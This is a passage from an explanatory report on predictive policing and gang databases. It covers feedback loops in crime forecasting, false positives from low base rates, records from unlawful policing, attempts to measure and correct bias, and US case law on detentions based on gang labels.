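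Lum and Isaac then fed the police data into an algorithm published by PredPol, a company selling place-based forecasts. Like a model of earthquake aftershocks, it gives each square a background rate of crime and raises the predicted rate there after every recorded incident, with the effect fading over time. For each day of 2011, the researchers noted which squares the algorithm would have selected for police to target, and these were mostly squares already over-represented in police records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across races. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes, not race.

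That result did not involve a feedback loop, because the forecasts did not change the data. In a second simulation, the researchers assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime in any square they targeted, and added those incidents to the next day's data. The algorithm's forecasts increasingly concentrated crime in the targeted squares. Because the 20 per cent figure was an assumption, the simulation shows which way the forecasts would move but not how fast in a real city.

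The Markup (2021) noted that the study did not use predictions that PredPol had actually given to police. Lum answered other objections in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016). One was that people do not always take drugs where they live. Lum replied that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at parties and nightclubs. This is only a partial answer, because a nightclub may be miles from a user's home, but it is hard to see how travel could explain a 200-fold difference.

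Another objection was that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum replied that the argument was about any model trained on uncorrected police records. This is true in principle, but drug offences are close to the worst case because the buyer and seller both want to avoid the police, whereas burglary victims often call them. In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, Lum said, "Drug crime is everywhere, but police only find it where they're looking," which is much less true of murder.

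Data used in gang cases also vary in how much they depend on police activity. Police learn about most people with gunshot wounds whether or not a patrol was nearby, but they find many illegal guns by stopping and searching people, and a gang label usually exists only because an officer decided to create one. Chicago's Strategic Subject List gave more weight to being assaulted or shot than to gang labels or drug arrests, so it depended less on past policing than a list based on drug arrests would have. Los Angeles's scoring system depended on it more than Chicago's did, because it gave people a point for every police contact.

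*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reviews studies of arrests and stops and concludes that arrest is a biased measure of reoffending. One study it cites estimated that police arrest Black people at more than twice the rate of white people. But that gap could also come from a difference in offending. The Oakland study is more useful on this point because it compared police records with an estimate from outside the police.

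### Two areas and an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to work out why the loop occurs, representing a department's crime records as coloured balls in an urn.

Suppose a department has one patrol and two areas, A and B. The urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, each standing for a past incident. Each morning someone draws a ball at random, sends the patrol to that ball's area, and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers an incident, the department adds a ball for that area. The starting numbers are invented, but the rules come from the researchers' model.

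First, suppose the two areas have the same amount of crime, and a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of discovering an incident in either one.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Balls at the start | 60 | 40 |
| Chance that the patrol goes there | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of discovering an incident once there | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the day adds a ball for this area | 6% | 4% |

On average, new balls arrive in the same six-to-four ratio as the old ones. After the next ball, A's expected share is (0.6 × 61 + 0.4 × 60) ÷ 101, which is still 60 per cent. The same calculation applies to every later ball, so the department never gets a reason from the records to move back towards an even split.

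The actual share can change through luck, because an early run of discoveries in one area brings more patrols there. Ensign and colleagues use a known result to show that the share eventually settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With 60 and 40 balls, A's final share falls between about 50 and 69 per cent in 95 out of 100 runs. With only 6 and 4, it falls between about 30 and 86 per cent equally often. A department with a long history therefore tends to keep its old imbalance, while one with a short history may get a new imbalance by chance. If the department ignored its records and tossed a coin each morning to decide where to patrol, it would find that the areas were alike.

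Now suppose that the patrol's chance of discovering an incident is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B. On the first day, the chance of adding a ball is 6 per cent for A and 4.4 per cent for B. B therefore gets 42.3 per cent of new balls, slightly more than the 40 per cent it already has. At a 50 per cent share, B would get 52.4 per cent of new balls, and at 90 per cent it would get 90.8 per cent, so its share keeps rising towards 100 per cent. Ensign and colleagues proved that the patrols settle on B with probability 1, even though B has only 52.4 per cent of the crime.

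But the proof concerns the very long run. A rough calculation with these numbers suggests that B would catch up with A after about 6,800 more incidents, which would take one patrol nearly 180 years to discover. B would not reach nine-tenths of the balls until police had discovered more than 100 trillion incidents. When crime rates are this close, a real department would stay near the 60/40 start for as long as it existed, sending more patrols to the area with slightly less crime.

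The drift is faster when crime rates differ more or when the software discards old incidents. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, starting with one ball for each recorded incident. The area with the most records started with 609 balls, the second with 379, and an area picked at random with 7. The survey estimates of daily drug incidents in those areas were 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36. The first area therefore had 87 times as many police records as the random one, but less than 1.6 times as many estimated drug incidents.

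The researchers gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing in each round to imitate PredPol's limited memory. In runs of 1,000 days, the urn came to send every patrol to the first area, whose fair share would have been 57 per cent when paired with the second area and 61 per cent when paired with the random one. The researchers also simulated a year of policing with PredPol's published algorithm 300 times. The share of patrols it sent to each area varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right level.

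The urn model leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, an area that gets more of them should have fewer incidents to discover, which would weaken the feedback loop or even reverse it. Deterrence matters most for crimes that a visible officer can prevent, such as street robbery, and less for gang labels, because an officer can add a teenager to a gang list whatever the teenager does.

### What calls from the public change

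Residents report crimes from areas that have no patrol that day. In the urn, these reports add balls for both areas, whichever one the patrol visits. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for A's long-run share of the patrols, *x*:

*x* = (1 + *k*)/2 − √[((1 + *k*)/2)² − *sk*]

Here *s* is A's true share of the crime, and *k* is the weight of reported incidents relative to the weighted difference in how often patrols discover crime in the two areas. So *k* is large when reports carry most of the weight or when patrols discover crime about equally often in both areas. The table applies the formula to invented crime rates, with equal weight for reported and discovered incidents.

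| Crime rates in A and B | B's true share of crime | B's long-run share of patrols, discovered incidents only | B's long-run share of patrols, with reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 50% | Depends on the start and on luck | 50% |
| 10% and 11% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| 10% and 30% | 75% | 100% | 82.3% |

Reported incidents stop patrols from all ending up in one area, and in the long run they also remove the effect of the 60/40 start. Some error remains, and it is larger when crime differs more between areas, which is when police have most use for a forecast.

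The formula assumes that residents report crime at its true rate. People who distrust the police may not call them, and Lum and Isaac said nobody knew how the effects of under-reporting and heavy patrols balance out. A neighbourhood's records could contain too many drug arrests and too few robberies, so its residents would get more searches and less protection.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to commercial software that forecasts where crime will happen. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) pointed out that companies generally keep their models secret, so outsiders could not tell whether any system in use was trained on arrests. The Strategic Subject List is known to have used arrests, because they were among its published attributes.

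A newer simulation produced more complicated results than the urn model. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used Baltimore crime records to compare PredPol's method with hot-spot mapping, an older technique that sends officers wherever recent crimes cluster. They simulated 300 days starting in January 2019 in eight settings, which varied by number of officers (40 or 400), crimes covered (all or only aggravated assaults) and whether reports from the public were included. A single officer in the right neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting each crime, and more officers raised the chance.

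The loop appeared under both PredPol and hot-spot mapping, so it does not depend on sophisticated software. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, and in most it treated Black and white neighbourhoods more equally than hot-spot mapping did. But inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew over time under PredPol in all eight, usually faster than under hot-spot mapping. Unlike the steady drift in the urn, the racial gap sometimes shrank for a while before it could grow again, because new reports moved officers to different places.

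The direction of the bias also depended on the data. PredPol's predictions shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. This is good evidence that such systems don't all drift towards the same people. However, the simulation treated the city's recorded crimes as all the crime that had happened. If Baltimore police had recorded too much crime in Black neighbourhoods before 2019, the simulation would have counted extra patrols there as fair. It also assumed the same reporting rate in every neighbourhood and, like the urn, ignored deterrence.

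### How a wrong label spreads through friends

Gang labels can spread from one person to another, as the federal points form allows, whereas a ball in the urn never changes from one area to the other. Suppose a department labels anyone officers have seen with two people already on its list. This rule and the teenagers in the example are invented.

Eight friends go to the same school, and none is in a gang. An officer misreads a photograph of Amir and Bea making a hand sign and labels them both gang members. Over the next few months, officers record who they see together.

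| Step | New label | Seen with |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Amir and Bea | Each other, in the misread photograph |
| 1 | Cole and Dina | Amir and Bea |
| 2 | Eli | Cole and Dina |
| 3 | Faye | Dina and Eli |
| 4 | Gus | Eli and Faye |

Only Hana, who knows Gus but none of the others, stays off the list. Seven people are now labeled as gang members, though none of them belongs to a gang. Gus has never met Amir or Bea, and his file doesn't mention the photograph, only that officers saw him with two "known members."

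Correcting the original mistake does not get the others off the list. If police realize they misread the photograph and delete Amir and Bea, Cole still spends time with Dina and Eli, who are both on the list. Each of the other four also has two labelled friends. The next time an officer sees Amir with Cole and Dina, Amir goes back on the list under the same rule. To clear the group, someone would have to check whether any file contains evidence that does not depend on another label.

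If Amir and Bea really had been gang members, the rule might have found others, since people often join gangs through friends. But it would have produced the same seven labels whether or not they were members. Real criteria are usually stricter, but the judges in *Diaz Ortiz v. Garland* found the same circularity in Boston's points system.

Whether a model repeats such mistakes depends on what it is trained to forecast. A model trained to predict who will get a gang label would learn that people with labelled friends are much more likely to get one, and might pick out Hana next. A model trained to predict shootings would give the labels of Gus and his friends little weight, because they were no more likely than other teenagers to be shot. That may partly explain why a gang label counted for so little in Chicago. Los Angeles police chose the points by judgement, so they had no such check.

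### Why most flags can be wrong

Even when mistakes don't spread, a search for something rare produces many false positives, as with the drivers the Border Patrol's software might flag. In an invented example, a city has 100,000 young people, of whom 1,000 are gang members (a base rate of 1 per cent). A model flags 80 per cent of the members and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

| | Gang members | Everyone else | Total |
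|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |

Only 800 of the 5,750 flags are right, or about 14 per cent.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, works out how good a model must be to do better. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a model flags people who have the trait than people who do not. The model in the example flags 80 per cent of members and 5 per cent of non-members, so its ratio is 16. For at least half the flags to be right, the ratio must equal or exceed the number of people without the trait for each person who has it. With a base rate of 1 per cent, that number is 99. The model would have to flag only about 0.8 per cent of non-members while still catching 80 per cent of members.

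The courtroom tools that Pollanen examined are much weaker than that. They forecast whether a defendant will be arrested for a violent crime, and their likelihood ratios are roughly 2 to 6. With a ratio of 4 and a base rate of 1 per cent, only 4 per cent of flags would be correct. These tools do not look for gang members, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the invented model overstates how accurate police flags would be.

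Police can reply that they would never screen every young person in a city. If they screened only 1,000 people, 200 of them members, the same model would flag 160 members and 40 others, so 80 per cent of its flags would be right. Starting with a narrower group is the best way to reduce false positives, but it works only if police choose that group using different evidence from the model's. If police chose the 1,000 people because of who their friends were, and the model flagged people on the same basis, the same fact would count twice and the model would do much worse.

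The false positives also affect the next round of data. Suppose officers stop each flagged person twice in a year, which means 9,900 stops of the 4,950 non-members. If one stop in 20 ended in an arrest for anything, such as cannabis or a missed court date, police would add 495 arrests to their records. Another 4,950 young people who behaved the same way but were never stopped would have none.

If the department retrained its model on those arrests, being flagged would appear to predict arrest, and the flagged group would score higher the following year. The stop forms would also name whoever was with the people stopped, so their friends could be flagged too. Each stop is a brief detention, so police would detain more innocent people even if nobody's behaviour changed.

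Parts of this cycle have occurred in practice. People on Chicago's list had more recorded police contacts than similar people who weren't on it, and in Los Angeles, such contacts raised people's scores. But no study has followed a gang list through several rounds of scoring and stops to measure how much of its growth came from errors already in it.

### The effect of unequal policing on accuracy

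*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) explains why a common test for bias can miss this problem. A tool passes the test if it gives the same score to any two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record. But if police are more likely to arrest one person than another for the same behaviour, their records will differ, and the tool will carry that difference into its scores. Adding police intelligence can introduce more bias.

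Pollanen shows that heavy policing also makes a tool less accurate for the people being policed. In his numerical example, two groups have the same 3 per cent rate of violent reoffending. The tool checks each person's record for ten yes-or-no marks, such as an earlier arrest, and flags people who have enough of them. Among people who will not reoffend, each mark appears on 15 per cent of records in the lightly policed group and 35 per cent in the heavily policed one.

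| | Lightly policed group | Heavily policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Future violent offenders whom the tool flags | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| Other people whom it flags | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 11% |

Having a little over twice as many marks leads to more than 13 times as many wrong flags, because the tool flags only people with several marks, and extra marks push many more people past the cut-off. Pollanen found a milder version of this pattern in Broward County, Florida, using data on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Black defendants had 1.8 times as many risk factors on average as white defendants, and COMPAS wrongly flagged them for violence 2.9 times as often.

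The example assumes that heavy policing adds marks only to people who will not reoffend. It would probably add them to future offenders too, and the tool would then catch more of those offenders. When Pollanen allowed for that, the gap in the share of correct flags narrowed from about six-fold to five-fold. It is unclear from the Broward data how much of the difference there came from policing, since the groups' behaviour may also have differed. The analysis also covers a single moment, so it leaves out the feedback loop, which could widen the gap further.

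### Records from periods of unlawful policing

The argument so far has assumed that officers honestly record what they see. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) examined police departments where government investigators or courts had found that they did not. They use "dirty data" to mean records produced by corrupt, biased or unlawful policing, including false arrests, planted evidence and manipulated crime statistics.

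They identified 13 jurisdictions in the United States that had used or developed predictive policing during a period covered by such an investigation or by a court-monitored settlement. In nine of them, records from the period of unlawful policing were available to train or inform the forecasting system. They could not tell whether this was true of the other four. They describe three cases in detail.

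Chicago is the strongest example. The US Department of Justice reviewed police records from 2011 to 2016 and found a pattern of unconstitutional force, with misconduct that disproportionately affected Black and Latino residents. Investigators found that some officers' reports did not match video, and that inaccurate reports had led to false arrests and convictions. For most of that period, police were running the Strategic Subject List, which calculated people's scores from arrests, so a false arrest could raise someone's score. According to Richardson and colleagues, 56 per cent of the city's Black men under 30 had a score.

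In New Orleans, the Department of Justice reported in 2011 that police had made unlawful stops, searches and arrests and had used excessive force, disproportionately against Black residents. The city agreed to court-supervised reforms in 2013. Richardson and colleagues thought it extremely likely that a predictive system there had used some of the tainted records, but officials had not released enough information for them to check. There was also extensive evidence of unlawful policing in Maricopa County, Arizona, their third case, but little public information about its forecasting. They warned that the county's records could affect neighbouring police departments that share data with it.

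The study by Richardson and colleagues is good evidence that bad records were available to forecasting systems, and that in Chicago arrests from the period went into the scores. They did not measure how these records affected any model's output, and they wrote that secrecy makes it hard to "draw a straight line" from unlawful policing to a particular system. The study therefore cannot show how many people got a higher score because of an unlawful arrest, or whether patrols in any city would have gone elsewhere without the bad data.

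Unlawful policing can also make records understate crime. Richardson and colleagues note that Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. A model trained on those figures would have underestimated violence and might have led police to send too few officers. There is no evidence that PredPol, which later worked with the department, used those figures.

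Companies have tried to avoid the problem by leaving out the most suspect records. PredPol said it excluded drug offences and traffic citations to remove officers' bias, and relied on crimes that victims reported. HunchLab, another place-based system, excluded arrests and gang status. Ensign and colleagues' results suggest this should help, because using reported incidents weakens the feedback loop. Richardson and colleagues doubt this is enough, since officers still decide what to record as a crime and the public's calls may also reflect prejudice. They cite a National Academies review that treated racial bias in calls to the police as an open question.

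A person-based model for gang violence has less other data to use if it leaves out the questionable records. Without arrests, stops and gang labels, Chicago's list would have kept only how often someone had been shot or assaulted, and even the age it used was the person's age at their latest arrest. To measure how much the unlawful arrests affected the scores, a researcher would have to remove them, refit the model and compare the results. Chicago police could not have done this, because they never obtained a copy of the algorithm.

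## Can the bias be measured and corrected?

Outsiders seldom see police forecasts, but reporters from Gizmodo, a technology news site, found some that PredPol had left on an unprotected web server. The Markup analysed these forecasts in 2021 and concluded that they fell disproportionately on Black, Latino and poor neighbourhoods. Three years earlier, PredPol's founders had reported from a trial in Los Angeles that the software did not change the ethnic make-up of arrests. Both findings can be true because the studies compared the software with different things.

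### Where PredPol's forecasts fell

Each forecast named a 500-by-500-foot square for officers to patrol during one shift. The Markup used 5.9 million forecasts made for 38 US police and sheriff's departments between February 2018 and January 2021. It matched each square to a census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. In each jurisdiction, it then took the 5 per cent of block groups with the most forecasts and the 5 per cent with the fewest, and compared the residents of each set with the overall population.

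| Group | Jurisdictions where its share was above average in the most-targeted areas | Jurisdictions where its share was above average in the least-targeted areas |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
| Latino residents | 21 of 38 | 7 of 38 |
| White residents | 8 of 38 | 28 of 38 |

Low-income households were also over-represented in the most-targeted areas of 27 jurisdictions. But the median correlation between an area's forecasts and its Black population was weak, at 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In one of the more extreme cases, in Jacksonville, Texas, the software forecast an assault or a vehicle burglary 12,187 times in under two years in a single block group of 1,810 people. PredPol said the department had set up too many shifts, which produced extra forecasts.

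The company's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data erroneous and incomplete, partly because it included reports PredPol had generated for testing after departments stopped using the software. The Markup had already removed forecasts from outside the periods of use it had confirmed. MacDonald also said that the software had no information about residents' race, and that areas got more patrol boxes because people there reported more crime. That reply is reasonable for burglary but poor for drug offences, which some departments used the software to forecast despite the company's advice. Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 forecasts of drug-related crime.

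The Markup could not check whether the forecast crimes happened, and it found little evidence that officers acted on the forecasts. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, showed that officers responded to fewer than 2 per cent of the forecasts there. In the 11 departments that released arrest data, police made arrests in the forecast areas at the same rate whether or not the software had forecast a crime there that day. The analysis is therefore strong evidence that the forecasts were unequal, but not that they led to extra arrests.

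### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses arrest records from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether that day's map came from an algorithm or a police analyst, and officers did not know which. The algorithm used only the times and places of reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars.

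| Division | Black and Latino share of arrests, analyst's maps | Black and Latino share of arrests, algorithm's maps |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| North Hollywood | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| Southwest | 96.1% | 97.3% |

The shares, which leave out people police recorded as neither Black, Latino nor white, barely differ. But this comparison covers arrests across a whole division, and only about 1 in 20 took place inside the boxes. The maps could hardly have changed the overall shares even if arrests inside the boxes had been very unequal.

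Arrests inside the boxes are a better test. After adjustment for the number of days, police made 326 arrests in the algorithm's boxes and 169 in the analysts'. The number of Black people arrested was 182 in the algorithm's boxes and 82 in the analysts'. The researchers found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests. In Southwest, for example, Black people made up 76 per cent of arrests in the algorithm's boxes and 70 per cent in the analysts'. That gap could be chance, or it could be a real difference that the trial was too small to confirm.

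The algorithm's boxes also contained more than twice as many reported crimes. Arrests per crime were about the same under both methods in two divisions and lower under the algorithm in Foothill. So the software sent officers to places with more crime, where they made more arrests, as an accurate forecast would.

Brantingham and colleagues disclosed in their article that Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol and were directors. The researchers published their arrest counts, so readers can check the arithmetic. The trial did not count stops or searches, which can burden people without leading to an arrest. The researchers also warned that "pessimism may be warranted" if police made forecasts from arrests or personal information, both of which gang databases contain.

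### Which comparison counts as bias?

Suppose a city's population is 30 per cent Black, and its police analysts put 60 per cent of patrol boxes in Black neighbourhoods. If software does the same, The Markup's method, which compares forecasts with the population, will find a large disparity, while the Los Angeles method, which compares the software with the analysts, will find none. The Markup's arrest data are consistent with this explanation, since in all 11 departments the areas with the most forecasts already had higher arrest rates than the rest of the jurisdiction.

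Neither comparison can show how many patrols this city's Black neighbourhoods should get. That depends partly on how much crime there is, which outsiders need to measure with data that does not come from police activity, such as the drug survey Lum and Isaac used in Oakland. It also depends on whether patrols are a benefit or a burden, and people disagree about that.

Ziosi and Pruss (2024), in *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, interviewed 18 people, mostly from the Chicago area, about a crime-forecasting algorithm published in 2022. No police department had adopted it. Its developers had found that when crime rose in wealthier neighbourhoods, arrests there rose too, while arrests in poorer neighbourhoods fell without a matching fall in crime. They took this as a reason to allocate patrols according to need.

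Several academics and officials agreed, and one researcher said that poor neighbourhoods were both over-policed and under-policed. A police officer saw no bias, saying of Black and brown neighbourhoods that "the data says that's where we need to be". Some people from community organisations thought police should not use the tool. One of them, who worked with people leaving prison, said that they would always face discrimination and "we don't need an algorithm to say that". Others wanted the city to spend money on jobs, housing and healing instead of patrols. Another research group had collected data on complaints against officers to monitor the police.

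The interviews show a range of views but not how common each one is. Only 18 of the 62 people whom Ziosi and Pruss approached took part, and two of them were police officers. People who accept the same figures may still want opposite remedies, so choosing a technical correction means assuming that one remedy is right.

### Discounting what patrols discover

Ensign and colleagues modelled the feedback loop as an urn of coloured balls and proposed a correction meant to stop it, in which a department discards discovered incidents in proportion to how often it patrols the area. If it sends officers to an area 90 per cent of the time, it discards 90 per cent of the incidents they discover there.

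In the earlier example of two areas with equal crime rates, the patrol goes to A 60 per cent of the time, so the department would keep 40 per cent of what it discovers there and 60 per cent of what it discovers in B.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the patrol goes there | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of discovering an incident once there | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the department keeps the record | 40% | 60% |
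| Chance that the day adds a record | 2.4% | 2.4% |

New records now arrive evenly and gradually dilute the old imbalance. With a single patrol, A's share would take more than five years to fall from 60 to 55 per cent, because the department discards about half of its discoveries. In the researchers' simulations with Oakland data, the correction kept PredPol's forecasts close to the right shares on average, though they still varied a lot between runs.

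The method assumes that officers discover crime equally well wherever they go. If they search teenagers in A and only drive through B, the records will still overstate crime in A. The department also has to know where its patrols went. In Los Angeles, where police had used PredPol for nearly ten years, an audit found that officers had recorded their time in its boxes inconsistently, according to Purves, Davis and Gilbert in *5 Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*.

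### Using only what the public reports

A department could instead ignore incidents that officers discover themselves. Purves and colleagues consider emergency calls a cleaner source than police reports, since even those reports can begin with an officer looking for crime.

Relying on calls to the police means assuming that people in different neighbourhoods are equally likely to report a crime. If residents of one area report half of its robberies and residents of another report a quarter, the second will look half as dangerous as it is compared with the first.

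Using reported crimes does not guarantee equal patrols either. PredPol relied mainly on them, and The Markup still found large disparities. Some of those disparities could reflect real differences in how often people become victims, and changing the data would not remove those differences.

### Removing the link with race

Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024), in *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management*, tried removing inputs closely related to race. Two of the researchers worked for SoundThinking, which sells ResourceRouter, the patrol software they tested. ResourceRouter draws on about 150 inputs, including past crimes, weather, places and census data.

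Researchers trained a predictive policing model and measured how much each input contributed to its forecasts and how strongly it correlated with the race or ethnicity of residents. They then removed inputs that scored too high on the two measures combined and retrained the model. They repeated this for up to five rounds, stopping early if accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent. They most often removed the poverty rate, the share of rented homes and household income. Across four unnamed police agencies, accuracy did not change significantly.

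Accuracy may have held up because the remaining inputs carried the same information, a possibility Einarsson and colleagues raise themselves. A model that loses the poverty rate can still use emergency calls, and if poorer areas make more calls, it may select the same squares as before. To find out whether the method helps, a department would need to compare the patrol maps from before and after, since the list of inputs doesn't show where officers will go.

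Another approach adjusts the patrols directly. According to The Markup, a 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The adjustment could reduce the gap, but it made the forecasts less accurate. PredPol did not adopt it, and MacDonald said it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

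His argument depends on patrols protecting people, and the evidence for that is mixed. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, ran a year-long experiment in Pittsburgh with 36 forecast hot spots at a time. They split each police zone in two and switched the extra patrols from one half to the other every week. Serious violent crime was 25 per cent lower in hot spots with extra patrols than in the others, and there were 40 per cent fewer Black and other non-white victims. The researchers found no sign that the patrols led to excessive arrests of minorities.

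Pittsburgh's officers were told to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement, and only foot patrols had a significant effect. The fall was also just 24 crimes. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* describes a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, where forecasts produced no meaningful drop in property crime. MacDonald could be right where patrols resemble Pittsburgh's. Where officers respond to a forecast by stopping and searching people, equal patrols would put less of the burden on residents of the targeted areas.

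### Forecasting who will be shot

Heller and colleagues changed the model to forecast who will be shot. Arrests for shootings are a poor record of who fired, because in the early 2010s Chicago police made arrests in under half of homicides and fewer than a tenth of non-fatal shootings. Records of who got shot are much more complete, because most victims go to hospital and Illinois requires hospitals to report gunshot wounds to police.

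The model used 1,411 pieces of information about each person from Chicago police records, covering the person's own arrests and experiences as a victim and those of people involved in the same incidents. The researchers trained it on data from earlier years and then used it to forecast shootings over the 18 months from April 2018, so it could not learn from the events it was predicting.

In the 2024 revision of their paper, 83 of the 500 people with the highest forecast risk were shot, or 16.6 per cent, up from about 13 per cent in the first version. The rate for the whole city was about 0.2 per cent. The forecasts were right on average for Black, white and Hispanic people, although they may have slightly overstated the danger to Hispanic people with the highest scores. Police records can therefore produce forecasts that are accurate on average for each group even if they contain too many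 arrests of Black men, provided that the outcome is recorded equally well for everyone. The ranking of individuals can still be unfair, because a man whom police arrest more often may get a higher score than another man in equal danger.

The forecasts miss many victims. A third of the 4,244 people shot in the test period had too little recent contact with police to get a forecast, and the 500 people ranked at highest risk included only 2 per cent of all victims. About three-quarters of Black male victims had a forecast, compared with half or fewer of those in other groups. A programme that relied on the list alone would miss a larger share of victims in those other groups.

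An earlier version of the model had helped choose men for READI Chicago, an experimental programme that used social services to prevent violence. The researchers estimated that a service that halved the risk of being shot for the 500 people ranked highest would be worth up to $190,900 per person. Offering it to the 417 who were not shot would cost money but would not restrict their freedom. If police used the same list to decide whom to stop, they would detain mostly people whom the model had identified as possible victims.

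### Why gang labels are harder to correct

The Chicago shooting forecasts could be checked because hospitals record gunshot wounds, but no comparable record shows who belongs to a gang. A model trained on gang labels can be tested only against other gang labels, so it can score well by repeating officers' mistakes.

In *Partially Generative Neural Networks for Gang Crime Classification with Partial Information*, Seo, Chan and colleagues (2018) built a neural network to classify violent crimes as gang-related or not. Their Los Angeles police data included 68,065 homicides, robberies and aggravated assaults from 2014 to 2016, of which gang officers had marked 10,860 as gang-related. Officers could mark a crime this way on any evidence that a suspect or victim was a gang member, or that the crime was consistent with gang activity, such as its location in a gang's territory.

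The network used basic facts that police have at once and an officer's written account, which may take longer. During training, it learned to produce a numerical stand-in for the account from the basic facts, so that it could classify a crime before the account was written. According to a 2018 news story reposted by The Living Library, this cut errors by nearly 30 per cent relative to a simpler version of the network. The researchers had not yet compared it with trained officers.

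An "error" here means a classification that differs from the gang officers'. Suppose police have wrongly listed a teenager as a gang member and someone robs him. Officers may mark the robbery as gang-related because of his label, and a network that correctly classifies it as unrelated to gangs would be counted as wrong. The written accounts can contain the same assumption. One that Seo and colleagues reproduce, about a fight with a bat, includes the statement that the suspects "are *** gang members". Even a comparison with trained officers would show only how consistently police apply the label.

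The other corrections do not help much either. A department could discount sightings in heavily patrolled places so that residents don't collect more points just for living there. But a sighting with a "known member" is still worthless if that person was never in a gang. Relying on reports from the public works better for robberies, which victims can report themselves, than for gang membership, where a neighbour's report is usually an opinion. Removing inputs linked to race would still leave friendships, which often follow the same streets and schools.

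Association data can be useful for forecasting something other than gang membership. Heller and colleagues used people's links to others in police incidents to forecast shootings, and could check how often they were right. *Early Identification of Violent Criminal Gang Members* (2015) also used such links, to pick out potentially violent people. The researchers hid one person's violent offences at a time and left the rest of the network visible. Heller and colleagues warn that randomly splitting connected people into training and test groups can exaggerate accuracy, because friends often have similar outcomes, so they tested their own model only on a later period. Neither study can show that someone with violent friends is in a gang.

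Posts have a similar problem, although better-informed readers could reduce it. *Can AI Reduce Gang Violence or Cause More Harm?* (Patton, 2018) describes a lab where social workers, computer scientists, formerly incarcerated people and community members interpret posts together. They are more likely than a distant officer to recognise a song lyric or a tribute to a dead friend. But Patton's earlier study of aggressive tweets found that informed readers also disagree, and even when they agree on what a post means, that does not establish that its author joined a gang.

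A confidential survey asking young people whether they belong to a gang would be the closest thing to an independent check. Some would lie, and researchers could not use the answers to correct individual files without breaking confidentiality, but they could estimate how many entries are wrong. If a survey suggested that an area had about 300 gang members and police had listed 1,500 of its residents, at least about 1,200 entries would be mistaken.

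## When is detention on such data unlawful, and what have governments done?

A person whom police have wrongly labelled a gang member can rarely prove the mistake, because there is no independent record to check. Courts usually ask instead whether officers had enough evidence of a crime to detain the person. In the United States, officers cannot lawfully stop or arrest someone only because of a gang label, a friendship or a risk score. They can, however, combine a label with other evidence, or detain the person for an unrelated offence they witness, such as driving without a seat belt.

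### What a label can add to suspicion

Judges weigh all the facts an officer knew at the time. In *United States v. Hammond* (2018), the federal appeals court based in Denver upheld a frisk of a man whom officers had linked to a gang. The court relied on that link, his recent possession of a weapon, his gang-coloured clothing and a current feud between gangs. The gang evidence was useful because it helped the court judge whether he was likely to be armed.

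Friendship alone is much weaker evidence. In *Sibron v. New York* (1968), an officer watched a man talk to known drug addicts for about eight hours without hearing a word or seeing anything change hands, then reached into the man's pocket and found heroin. The Supreme Court held the search unlawful because talking to addicts does not show that someone is dealing drugs. An officer who has seen a teenager nine times with friends listed in a gang file, as Boston police had seen Cristian Diaz Ortiz, has similarly weak grounds.

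Being with other people counts more toward probable cause when it links everyone present to a particular crime. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine behind the back armrest of a car with three men in it, and none of them would say who owned the drugs. The Supreme Court held that officers had probable cause to arrest any of the three.

By the same reasoning, a post can justify a detention when it gives officers specific facts about a crime. If a man barred by law from owning a gun livestreams himself holding one on a named corner, officers who arrive ten minutes later have such facts. They would not have them from a photograph taken last year that shows a hand sign.

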